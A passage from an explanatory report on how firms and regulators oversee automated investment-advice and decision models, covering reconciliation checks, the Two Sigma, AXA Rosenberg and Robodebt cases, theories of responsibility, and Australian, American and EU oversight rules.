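The arithmetic also helps explain why firms adopted file review. A bad human adviser tends to repeat her mistakes. If she gives unsuitable advice to a third of her clients, six of her files picked at random will include at least one unsuitable case 91% of the time. A firm that checks six files from each adviser therefore has a reasonable chance of finding the bad advisers, though the Australian auditors still missed some. A robo-adviser uses one model for everyone, and a rare fault in it may affect only accounts with some unusual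 feature.

Choosing files by account type can help reviewers find faults that affect few accounts. A random sample of 60 would probably contain none of the joint trusts that Betterment's software missed, but a reviewer who took three files from every type of account would have included some. This works only if the affected accounts fall into a category the reviewer has thought of. The database error affected "certain accounts", and the SEC does not identify any visible feature they shared.

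### Comparing every account

A firm can find rare faults by checking every account for one specific problem. For the Betterment errors, it can compare a list of the accounts whose owners switched on tax-loss harvesting with a list of the accounts that the software scanned for losses. Accountants call this kind of comparison reconciliation. A short program matches the lists by account number and prints every account that appears on only one.

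Suppose 300,000 clients have switched the service on and the software has scanned 299,850 of their accounts. The program prints the 150 accounts that the software missed. It has to match individual accounts, not just totals, because the software might also have scanned 150 accounts whose owners had never asked for the service. Both totals would then be 300,000, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the fault.

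Some mismatches will not be errors. A client may have opened her account that afternoon, or chosen the one outside portfolio at Betterment that did not support tax-loss harvesting. If the program lists 2,000 accounts and 1,850 have explanations like these, a reviewer still has to sort them, but this is a much better use of her time. At 15 minutes per file, she could review all 2,000 in 500 hours, and she would know what to ask about each one. Once she has explained the common cases, the program can leave them out the next day.

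The same method works for other faults in this subject, both real and hypothetical.

| Fault | What to compare for every account | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tax-loss harvesting switched off by mistake | Clients' choices and the software's record of scans | An account that the client switched on but the software did not scan |
| Wash sales | Sales at a loss and purchases of the same fund up to 30 days before or after | A matching purchase |
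| Months read as years | The time horizon on the form and the one used in scoring | Two different lengths of time |
| A rebalancing threshold of 50 instead of 5 | The portfolio's actual and target proportions of shares | A gap of more than five points and no trade |

The firm can also miss an error by making the comparison too rarely. Betterment's marketing promised daily scans when its software was scanning each account only every other day. A weekly check would have found that every account had been scanned, while a daily check would have shown about half of them missing each day.

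The two lists also have to come from separate sources. If a supervisor at Betterment had taken her list of clients from the same faulty data that the software used, the two lists would have matched. To find the error, she would have needed the original record of what each client chose.

Firms do not always have such records. When the large Australian institutions began using data analysis to identify risky advisers, they found that some of their older data was unreliable, missing or on paper, and that mergers had left them with incompatible computer systems. Robo-advisers should find it easier to keep records because their clients make choices online, but Betterment lacked accurate records of those choices until October 2017.

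A more basic limit of reconciliation is that it can detect only the errors someone has thought to check for. It would not have revealed the problem with Ally Invest's cash allocations, because they followed the design. A person reading a handful of files may notice something nobody anticipated, as ASIC did when it sampled files from Lime FS and found advice that contradicted itself. Sampling also takes little effort and works well for faults that are common and visible in the file, so a firm has good reason to use both methods.

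Accurate records help supervisors catch model errors only if someone compares them with what the model did. After October 2017, Betterment apparently had an accurate list of the clients who had turned on tax-loss harvesting, but the trust-account error lasted another eight months and the database error another 15.

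## Who is responsible for a faulty model, and why do known faults go unfixed?

A known fault in a model can go unfixed because the person who finds it has no authority over the model, or because the people with authority disagree about the remedy or prefer to keep quiet. The fullest public account of a firm that left a known weakness in place concerns Two Sigma, a New York hedge-fund manager. Its models forecast the prices of shares and other investments and, unlike a retail adviser's, don't use questionnaires about clients' plans. But like a robo-adviser, the firm lets models decide what to do with clients' money and relies on staff to keep those models sound.

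### Two Sigma's open settings

The SEC set out the case in January 2025 in *In the Matter of Two Sigma Investments, LP and Two Sigma Advisers, LP*, which the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. In March 2019, the firm's staff warned that people could change a model's settings without approval. The teams could not agree on a fix, so people could still make unapproved changes. The firm in the hypothetical house-buyer example had much the same weakness, since nobody had to approve the change to its form.

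After an accident in May 2022, Two Sigma began requiring a written request for each change, but engineers carried out the requests without reviewing them. In August 2023, nearly four and a half years after the warning and 15 months after the new procedure began, the firm discovered that one employee had made unauthorised changes to 14 models.

The employee was Jian Wu, a researcher who designed forecasting models. In September 2025 the SEC sued him and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that, starting in November 2021, he made changes that caused his models to copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, and that he presented those forecasts as new.

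A model that copies another model's forecast can do harm even if the original forecast is good. Suppose a firm buys $1 million of a share for every independent model that predicts its price will rise. If three models predict a rise, the firm should buy $3 million. If a fourth model copies one of them without the firm's knowledge, the firm buys $4 million, although it has no new information about the share. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

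Some funds gained over $400 million from the changes, and others lost about $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the losses and paid a $90 million penalty. Our Town Downtown's *Feds Seek to Seize UES Condo from Chinese Whiz after Indictment* puts the gains at $450 million and the losses at $170 million, and reports that employees invest in some of the funds that gained.

No court has tested the allegations against Wu, whom prosecutors described as a fugitive in September 2025. According to Our Town Downtown, he had earlier gone to court over what he called defamatory statements by Two Sigma, and his lawyers wrote that the firm had paid him in line with exceptional performance. The findings about the firm's controls don't depend on his guilt, because the same weakness could have let through an honest modeller's typing error.

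### Why nobody closed the gap

Several teams at Two Sigma had a stake in the settings, but apparently nobody decided for all of them. A worthwhile repair can stall in this position, as an example with some invented figures illustrates. Suppose the weakness has a 5% chance each year of costing the firm $255 million, the sum of Two Sigma's repayments and penalty. The expected cost is about $12.8 million a year, so a $3 million repair would pay for itself in about three months. But if the engineering team has to fund the repair from its own budget and would bear only a tenth of any loss, the repair would take more than two years to pay off for that team. The modellers may oppose it too, because approvals would slow their work. Each team can act sensibly in its own interest while the firm makes a bad choice, unless someone above both can make them accept the repair.

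*A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes how John Overdeck ran Two Sigma's modellers and his co-founder, David Siegel, ran its engineers. They had to agree on most decisions. *Cofounders of a $60 billion hedge fund disagree about nearly everything* (Parmar, 2023) reports that by March 2023 their disputes were so bad that the firm disclosed them to regulators as a material risk. The filing, quoted by Business Insider India, mentioned a failure to agree on "defining roles, authorities, and responsibilities" for a range of senior officers. Two Sigma therefore told investors that it had not settled who was responsible for what five months before it discovered the changes to its models.

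The SEC did not blame the feud for the open settings. The timing only partly supports such a link, because the founders' relationship deteriorated further during the pandemic, which began a year after the staff's warning. Modellers and engineers could also easily disagree about who should control a database in a firm whose founders were good friends.

The written requests introduced in 2022 were useful because a record of who asked for what makes an investigation easier. But a record prevents harm only if somebody reads it and can refuse the request. An engineer who is asked to change a setting from 0.2 to 0.8 can check that the form is complete and that the new number is 0.8. To judge whether 0.8 is reasonable, the engineer would need to know what the setting does, what the validator approved, and why the modeller wants something different. If the firm gives engineers neither this information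 nor the job of asking for it, the form adds a step without preventing harmful changes.

Wu's pay made the problem worse. Prosecutors allege that his changes brought him about $23 million for a single year, according to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. An anonymous social media post that many people attribute to him put his 2020 pay at $4.2 million. Paying modellers for what their models add encourages them to build better models, but it equally encourages them to make models look better than they are, so the firm has to check the results independently. Prosecutors also allege that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, so he supplied part of the evidence used to set his bonus.

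The overall results would not have raised much alarm. The gains in some funds exceeded the losses in others, and managers are less likely to investigate an unexpected profit. The $165 million in losses was less than 0.3% of the roughly $60 billion Two Sigma managed in 2023, though it was presumably a larger share of the accounts that lost money. A supervisor who watched only total profit could have missed the problem for years. Comparing each model's current settings with the approved ones would have worked much better, and the same kind of reconciliation would have exposed Betterment's errors.

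### The error that AXA Rosenberg concealed

At AXA Rosenberg, a California firm that managed investments for institutions, one person had more than enough authority to order a repair, but he ordered his staff to keep quiet about the fault. The SEC's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011) describes the firm's model in three parts. One estimated how attractive each company's shares were, another estimated risk, and the third, the optimiser, weighed the two and recommended a portfolio.

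In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk model. Some of its parts sent the optimiser percentages and others sent decimals, and two programmers made an error in the optimiser code that was supposed to put them on the same scale. Suppose the risk of holding too many oil shares was 4%. A part that worked in decimals would send 0.04. Without the conversion, the optimiser would treat this as 0.04%, a hundredth of the true figure, so the risk would barely limit how many oil shares it chose.

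Nobody independently checked the two programmers' code, and simulations before release did not reveal the error. It went unnoticed for 26 months, until June 2009, when an employee testing a newer version of the risk model saw that the old and new results differed unexpectedly. He presented the problem at a meeting and argued for fixing it at once. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the staff who knew to tell no one else and said the correction could wait for the new version. When the employee asked whether to inform the group's chief investment officer, Rosenberg told him not to.

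Clients had meanwhile been complaining that their portfolios held too much in certain industries, which was a symptom of the error. These complaints had led a team in London to test the model, and by August the team was close to finding the error. In early September some of the staff in California admitted to the London team that it existed. On 24 September the investment committee approved a change that corrected the error for American portfolios, but some members did not know about the error or that they were approving a fix for it. When a director asked about the model's poor performance in October, Rosenberg, the chairman, replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive learned the truth in late November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him, and clients learned it the following April.

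The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million, or roughly $357,000 per affected portfolio. The firm's written escalation policy required staff to report any breakdown in controls that caused a loss of $25,000 to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel. The average loss on a single affected portfolio was about 14 times that threshold. Such a policy depends on the firm's leaders wanting to know about errors. In this case, the employee who found the error did report it to the chairman.

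The SEC's second case, against Rosenberg, helps explain why so many people obeyed him. He had written the original model. He owned or controlled 21% of the group and led an undisclosed "micro group" whose members were the only people with full access to the code, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011). He also sat on a special board that settled any deadlock among the directors. Mills's two conditions for meaningful human control are understanding and authority, and Rosenberg probably had more of both than anyone in the robo-adviser cases. A firm also needs somebody who can overrule such a person, or at least bypass him.

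Concealment caused only part of the loss. The error ran unnoticed for more than two years, then for another three to five months after Rosenberg knew about it. The SEC found that this wait caused additional losses but did not put a figure on them. Its press release makes the delay sound like the cause of the whole loss, saying that the firm did not disclose the error to clients until April 2010, "causing them $217 million in losses" (SEC, 2011). Independent review of the code in 2007 might well have saved clients more than prompt disclosure in 2009.

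### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme collected debts from people on welfare and gave no investment advice, but its faults were also flagged early and fixed late. The government took each person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with their benefit payments. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, $26,000 in total, then had no job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If she couldn't produce old payslips to disprove this, she could receive a demand for money she did not owe.

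The program worked as its designers intended, like the cash allocations at Schwab and Ally Invest. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging income this way did not fit the law. The government launched the scheme anyway and used the method until November 2019. Front-line staff could see the errors, and one compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, sent the head of her department a detailed account of them in early 2017. In total, the government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people and had to refund about A$750 million that they had paid.

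Taylor understood the problem better than most of her superiors, but she had no power to stop the letters. Senior officials had that power, but they also had political reasons to keep a scheme that promised large savings. The firms' cases involve fewer and richer people. The welfare recipients were far less likely to be heard than AXA Rosenberg's institutional clients, whose complaints at least prompted the London team to start work.

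| Case | When insiders knew | Why the fault stayed | Who paid or faced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Sigma | March 2019 to August 2023 | Teams could not agree on a fix | The firm; the modeller faces charges |
| AXA Rosenberg | June to November 2009 | The chairman ordered silence and delay | The firms and the chairman |
| Robodebt | 2014 to November 2019 | Officials disregarded legal advice and staff warnings | The government; some officials for misconduct |

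### Many hands and the nearest human

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). A program's designers, programmers, testers and managers can each do a small part of the work without any of them doing anything that looks seriously wrong.

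To decide who is to blame, Thompson wanted to ask what each person contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they were free to act otherwise. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole organisation equally. At Two Sigma, the staff who gave the warning in 2019 knew about the problem but could not settle it. The engineers who carried out written requests contributed to later changes, but reviewing them was apparently not their job. The managers who failed to agree knew about the gap and could presumably have taken the disagreement higher, so by Thompson's test they seem more responsible for the delay than the engineers.

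The idea fits Two Sigma's delay well, but it fits the changes themselves poorly because the SEC attributes them to one man. It hardly fits AXA Rosenberg, where several people kept the secret because one of them told them to.

Another risk is that an organisation will too readily blame a person who had only limited control over what an automated system did. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC puts it. Elish drew the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators had to take over from automation they had trouble understanding.

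In hybrid advice, the nearest human is the adviser who approves the plan. If the house-buyer loses a quarter of her deposit, the only signature in her file is that of an adviser who never saw the number the scoring rule used. A complaint will name that adviser. In the United States it may go on the adviser's public disciplinary record, which future clients and employers can look up, while the developer who changed the form has no such record.

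The enforcement cases do not follow this pattern. AXA Rosenberg's companies paid $217 million to clients and a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg himself paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. According to the SEC (2012), it brought no case against a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive about the error and then helped its investigation. Its two enforcement actions did not name the programmers who made the error. Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program* reports that Thomas Mead, the director of the research centre, indicated that he would resign within a year. The firm also paid investors $65 million to settle a lawsuit, and its assets fell from about $70 billion to $29 billion in 18 months, partly because clients left over the error (Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011)).

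Wu is not a good example of a moral crumple zone either, since he allegedly had extensive control over the models and used it for his own benefit. But a version of Elish's concern still applies to Two Sigma. The firm and one modeller publicly bore the consequences, and the SEC's order did not charge any of the managers who had left the settings open for four years. Focusing on a rogue employee makes it easy to forget the managers.

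Blame for Robodebt fell more widely, but with little effect. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had already left the public service.

Enforcement orders may leave out cases in which a junior person takes the blame, because regulators look for firms with money to repay clients and for executives with clear authority. A firm that quietly dismisses an adviser for approving a bad plan will not appear in such an order, although that is where a moral crumple zone would most likely occur. There is a hint of this in the Australian Unity case, where the court traced the failures to a project manager, although someone senior must have assigned the job.

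### Who answers in law

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act lets the SEC penalise firms and individual supervisors if they fail to reasonably supervise a person in their charge who breaks securities law. A supervisor has a defence if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and she carried out her duties under them and had no reason to think that others were ignoring them.

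The statutory duty to supervise applies when a supervised person commits a violation, and a model is not a person. If a coding error harms clients but nobody has broken the law, there may be no legal failure to supervise, however poor the supervision was. The SEC could use the duty against Two Sigma because an employee had allegedly committed fraud. For a model error alone, it has to rely on the firm's fiduciary duty to clients or on a separate rule that requires written compliance procedures. It used both against AXA Rosenberg's research company.

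The SEC confronted the problem of many hands in an older case, *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992), about the investment bank Salomon Brothers. In April 1991 four executives learned that a senior trader had submitted a false bid in an auction of government debt. They agreed that the firm should report it, but each left the matter to somebody else. Salomon did not make the problem public until August. Three of the four paid penalties of $50,000 to $100,000. The SEC reasoned that whether someone is a supervisor depends on his responsibility, ability or authority to affect the employee's conduct. It also said that once several executives know of serious misconduct, they have to make clear which of them will deal with it.

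By that reasoning, a manager who hears that anyone can change a model's settings should not assume that another team will handle it. But the Salomon executives knew what a particular trader had done, while the managers at Two Sigma knew in 2019 only that misconduct or a mistake was possible, so a regulator has a much weaker case against any one of them.

The UK tries to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Since December 2019, the Senior Managers regime has covered almost all firms that the FCA authorises. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area of responsibility, the FCA can take action against the manager personally if it shows that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Mills would apply the same principle of a responsible person to AI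 agents.

A dispute like Two Sigma's would be harder to sustain under such a system if somebody's statement covered the model's settings, but that is not guaranteed. The regime has a dedicated role for operations and technology, which only larger or more complex firms must fill. In a small advice firm, the responsibility probably falls by default on the chief executive, who may know nothing about the model.

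British regulators have penalised few senior managers. One was Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose move to a new computer system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620 in 2023 for not doing enough to make sure that the system's supplier, another company in TSB's parent group, was ready. He had accepted the supplier's assurances too easily, much as a reviewer might accept a model's recommendation.

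Personal liability gives a manager a reason to fix a fault that two teams would otherwise leave to each other. It also gives him a reason not to hear about faults, since it is hard to argue that ignoring a written warning was reasonable. Staff may learn that he doesn't welcome such warnings. At AXA Rosenberg, the person with the most to lose from disclosure ordered the concealment, although nobody can say whether he was thinking about liability, reputation or the value of his 21% stake. Regulators can reduce this problem by being lenient with people who speak up, as the SEC was with the executive who wanted the chief executive informed.

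Regulators can also protect the people who contact them. An employee whose colleagues have argued about a fault for years may have nobody else to tell. Two Sigma had required departing employees to declare that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency, and the SEC found that this broke its whistleblower protection rule.

### When a vendor supplies the model

Many firms buy or rent the model from another company, but in both countries the advisory firm still owes its clients the same duties. In 2022 the SEC proposed detailed rules on how advisers should check companies they outsource important work to. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so advisers' general duties still govern this outsourcing.

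The contract may leave most of the cost with the party that knows least about the model. Suppose an advice firm pays a vendor $200,000 a year, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. An error in the vendor's code then costs the firm's clients $2 million. The firm compensates them and recovers $200,000 from the vendor. It bears 90% of the loss, although it has never seen the code and the vendor's engineers could have found the error. Nissenbaum similarly complained in 1996 that software companies claimed the rights of ownership while disclaiming responsibility for defects.

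In the AXA Rosenberg case, the SEC could charge both the company that developed the model and the one that used it to manage clients' money. The two companies belonged to the same group, and both were registered investment advisers. An independent software company that only licenses a program to advisers and gives no advice itself may not have to register, in which case the SEC has much less direct power over it.

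The SEC penalised both the vendor and the advisers in the case of F-Squared Investments, which sold a model-driven strategy for choosing funds. F-Squared had advertised more than seven years of results as real. The SEC found in 2014 that they were hypothetical and that a calculation error had inflated them. F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and paid $35 million. In 2016 the SEC penalised 13 advisory firms that had repeated the claims to their own clients, in amounts from $100,000 to $500,000 each. It faulted them for passing on the results without first getting enough documents to support them, but did not expect them to have found the calculation error.

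## Do rules that require human oversight make advice safer?

Some rules on automated advice require firms to test their models and to stop giving advice when they find a fault. Others require a person to monitor the model, on the assumption that she will notice when it goes wrong. Testing can protect clients even if the firm's reviewers are bad at catching errors. Human monitoring depends on that skill, but few rules require firms to check whether their reviewers have it.

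### Green's case against oversight rules

The best-known criticism of these rules concerns governments. Ben Green, who studies how public agencies use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that they can do harm, in four steps:

1. The policies let agencies use algorithms on the understanding that people will oversee them.
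2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them.
3. The promise of oversight therefore gives a false sense of security. It makes faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them.
4. When an algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who was supposed to prevent it.

Suppose an agency will adopt a tool only if fewer than 3% of final decisions are wrong. The tool is wrong 10% of the time, so the agency would reject it if no one reviewed its decisions. But the agency assumes that a reviewer will catch four errors in five, which would leave 2% of decisions wrong, and it adopts the tool. If she catches only three in ten, 7% of decisions are wrong, even if she never overturns a correct decision.

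If the agency would have bought the tool anyway, a reviewer who catches three errors in ten is better than none. Most advice firms probably would go ahead anyway, because a robo-adviser saves money by doing without people. The false sense of security is more likely to affect clients than firms. Customers of the German savings bank were more willing to follow advice when a banker had worked on it.

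The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms also needs some qualification. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, human oversight failed to stop a biased model from influencing decisions, which supports Green. But Lu's loan evaluators improved on an accurate algorithm when they could see the reasons for its output. This evidence is a better reason to distrust untested reviewers than to give up on human review.

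Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green extends his analysis beyond government, but a private adviser has no electorate. The nearest equivalent would be a regulator that examines the evidence before launch.

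A small firm could not afford an experiment like the Joint Research Centre's, but it could test its reviewers by slipping faulty plans into their files. If it planted 50 and they caught 30, the firm could be fairly confident that they catch between 46% and 72% of such faults. The test would not show how well they catch other kinds of fault.

The regulator would also need to set a pass mark. Suppose a model's advice is still wrong on 7% of files after review, while human advisers working alone are wrong on 12%. If the regulator blocked the model because human oversight of it was weak, clients would get worse advice.

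### What a person offers besides catching errors

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, favour involving a person because she may correct errors, can answer for the outcome, and can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. They acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on the system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but think the extra safeguard still seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. Green would presumably reply that a safeguard can make things worse if people take bigger risks because of it.

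Accountability is a weaker reason to require human oversight in finance than it first appears. A person or an organisation has to be liable, because a program cannot compensate anyone or be deterred by a penalty. But an advice firm already owes its clients suitable advice, and they can complain if they don't get it. They can do so whether or not an employee signed the plan, so the signature mainly affects which employee gets the blame.

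Empathy matters most when a form leaves something out. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who extends a deadline after learning that a struggling student has to care for siblings. Similarly, an adviser might learn that a client supports a sick parent and needs more cash than the model allows for. The interviews with German lenders showed that the freedom to make such exceptions can also hurt people.

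The best reason to keep a person involved is probably that clients need someone to appeal to. If the house-buyer calls to ask why 80% of her deposit is in shares, she will probably mention that she needs the money in five years, which is what the model got wrong. The employee who takes the call doesn't have to search 40 plausible files for the error, because the client has pointed to it.

Inquiries of this kind exposed both of Betterment's coding errors. But an appeal helps other clients only if someone checks whether they have the same problem, and a client who cannot see her loss will not appeal.

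### What Australia asks of a robo-adviser

Australia's guidance is unusually specific about what supervisors should do. ASIC's *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), usually called RG 255, requires a robo-adviser to have at least one responsible manager who meets the training standards for human advisers. Those standards apply to people who give advice, and no person gives fully automated advice, so without this requirement a robo-adviser might employ nobody qualified to judge its advice.

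The firm should also have someone who understands the rationale, risks and rules behind its algorithms, though not necessarily the code, and someone who can review the advice. If these are different people, the firm has to make sure they talk to each other. Betterment lacked adequate procedures for that until 2021.

ASIC also expects the firm to:

- test its algorithms before launch and regularly afterwards, following a written strategy;
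- control changes, prevent unauthorised access, and keep records of changes for seven years;
- have a qualified person review a sample of the advice, with closer scrutiny after a change;
- suspend advice if an error is likely to cause losses or break the law, and not resume until it has fixed the error.

Reviewers should use their judgement and not treat the review as a "tick-a-box" exercise. Suspending the algorithm is unlikely to be enough, so the firm should also find the clients who received bad advice and compensate them for any loss. Two Sigma would have fallen short of these standards because it left its settings open, and Betterment because it did not look for other affected clients.

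The guide also covers cases that a model should not handle alone. If a client gives inconsistent answers, the firm should let her correct them, contact her, or turn her away. ASIC is more likely to scrutinise a tool that gives advice to everyone who applies. In one of ASIC's examples, a client's circumstances are too complicated for the tool, so it passes her to an adviser, who can see her answers and checks them with her. That adviser has a specific question to answer and can get information the model didn't have, which helped the Chinese loan officers.

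Even so, the guide might not have protected the house-buyer. ASIC calls for heightened scrutiny after any change to an algorithm, but the developer changed the form and left the scoring code alone. A firm that defined its algorithm narrowly might think the change needed no extra review. The guide would work better if it called for heightened scrutiny after a change to anything that affects the advice.

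ASIC also warns firms that if supervisors miss a fault in an algorithm, an insurer may treat the resulting losses as a single claim, even if they affect many clients. Suppose 2,000 clients lose $1,500 each, or $3 million in total, and the policy pays at most $1 million per claim. The firm would have to pay the other $2 million itself.

Much of RG 255 describes what ASIC "expects", but a firm may meet its legal duties in other ways. According to Money Management's *Could digital advice tools place licensees at risk of class action?*, ASIC may ask licence applicants about their technology and the level of human review. These questions before launch resemble the first stage of Green's proposal, although describing the level of review is much easier than proving that the review works.

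The guide had been in place for about three years when Lime FS closed its two advice tools, so it did not prevent that firm's contradictory recommendations. But ASIC found the problems by reviewing a sample of files, a method it also recommends to firms. ASIC has made only minor updates to RG 255 since 2016. In May 2026, it and the prudential regulator, APRA, published broader expectations on AI governance, as the industry body FSC (2026) noted.

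### American and European conduct rules

American rules for brokers developed around supervising people. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a brokerage firm to supervise its staff under written procedures and to make a qualified manager responsible for each line of business. These managers review transactions and correspondence. A companion rule requires the firm to test its procedures every year. A manager can ask a broker why she recommended a fund, but Rule 3110 does not explain how to find out why a model recommended one.

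FINRA has tried to fill the gap with guidance. In a 2016 report on digital advice, it described good practices such as checking that a model's method suits its purpose, understanding its data and testing its output. In 2024 it reminded firms that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

The SEC regulates most American robo-advisers as investment advisers. One of its rules requires them to have written compliance procedures, review these annually and appoint a chief compliance officer. That rule had been in force for well over a decade when SEC examiners reported in 2021 that many robo-advisers did not test their advice. Requiring a responsible officer and an annual review evidently did not ensure that anyone checked the model.

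In the EU, a regulation under MiFID II, the main law on investment services, holds firms just as responsible for suitable advice when they use an automated system. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, expects robo-advisers to have staff who understand the algorithms and can review the advice. Its guidelines on testing, changes and suspension closely resemble Australia's. ESMA also asks firms to explain to clients how far humans are involved.

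None of these rules requires a person to approve every recommendation. They leave each firm to decide how much human review its service needs.

American banking regulators went further in describing what makes a reviewer effective. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk that called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Two Sigma's engineers did not provide it, because they carried out written requests without reviewing them.

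In April 2026, the banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version that excludes generative AI. Guidance for banks does not cover independent robo-advisers, although they could adopt the same principles.

In July 2023 the SEC also proposed a rule that did not depend on a reviewer. It covered "predictive data analytics", a term broad enough to include many of the models that guide investors. Firms would have had to look for conflicts of interest in this technology and eliminate or neutralise, rather than just disclose, any that put their interests ahead of investors'.

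The SEC's proposed rule might have caught Ally Invest's cash allocation. Critics objected that the rule was broad enough to apply to a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so the general duties of brokers and advisers still govern these conflicts.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, the customer explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards allows it. In the first two cases, the customer can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

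The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a person who signs off on everything. The EU's Court of Justice made that tactic riskier in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

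Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this can be true even if an employee at the lender has the power to decide otherwise. The test is whether the score was decisive in practice. This is much closer to Green's concern than a test based on the number of people involved.

It could also encourage bad overrides. A firm might press staff to overturn some decisions just to show that they think independently, and if the model is usually right, overrides chosen at random would mostly be wrong. A regulator would need to ask how often reviewers overrode the model and what they knew when they did.

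It is less clear how Article 22 applies to investment advice. A recommendation that a client can reject may not count as a decision about her, while a service that trades automatically looks more like one. Even then, the firm could probably rely on her contract or consent to justify the automated decision. The house-buyer would have a right to human intervention, but she would need to suspect something was wrong before she used it.

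The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of Article 22 but still treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that human overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the firms that use these systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

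The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice. A bank would therefore need a trained overseer for an AI system that helps it refuse a customer a €5,000 loan, but not for one that puts her €50,000 of savings in the wrong portfolio.

The European Commission can add uses to the list, but even that might not cover a simple questionnaire that turns answers into points, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules people wrote. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the definition covers even SCHUFA's scoring system.

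The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to refer explicitly to a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this requirement as a duty to put a notice in the instructions. They argue that, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that actually reduce the bias.

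The cockpit experiment gives some reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough. A warning might make an overseer more sceptical of the system's recommendations without making her check the cases it ignores, as with the students who learned about the bias beforehand.

The Act also gives the duty to enable awareness of the bias to the provider, which controls only some of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many files the overseer must review and how much training she gets. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read as requiring deployers to enable awareness too, at least where they control the causes of the bias. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise how the Act divides duties between providers and deployers, and note that it has no provisions on how long human oversight should last.

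Providers might also overcorrect. To protect itself, a provider could fill the screen with warnings that the system may be unreliable, which might lead overseers to reject sound output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions.

Enforcement would probably depend on expert testimony about people's working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. An adviser who approved 40 plans in 40 minutes would find it hard to claim she had considered each one. Such records can show that a process was careless even when nobody can prove what the right decision was.

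Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about an exception that sometimes lets a provider decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because it only checks a completed human assessment. A person may still defer to a system that is only supposed to support her. For credit scoring, the exception is narrower than it looks, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

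If we apply each set of rules to the house-buyer, whose five years the model read as 60, the differences are considerable.

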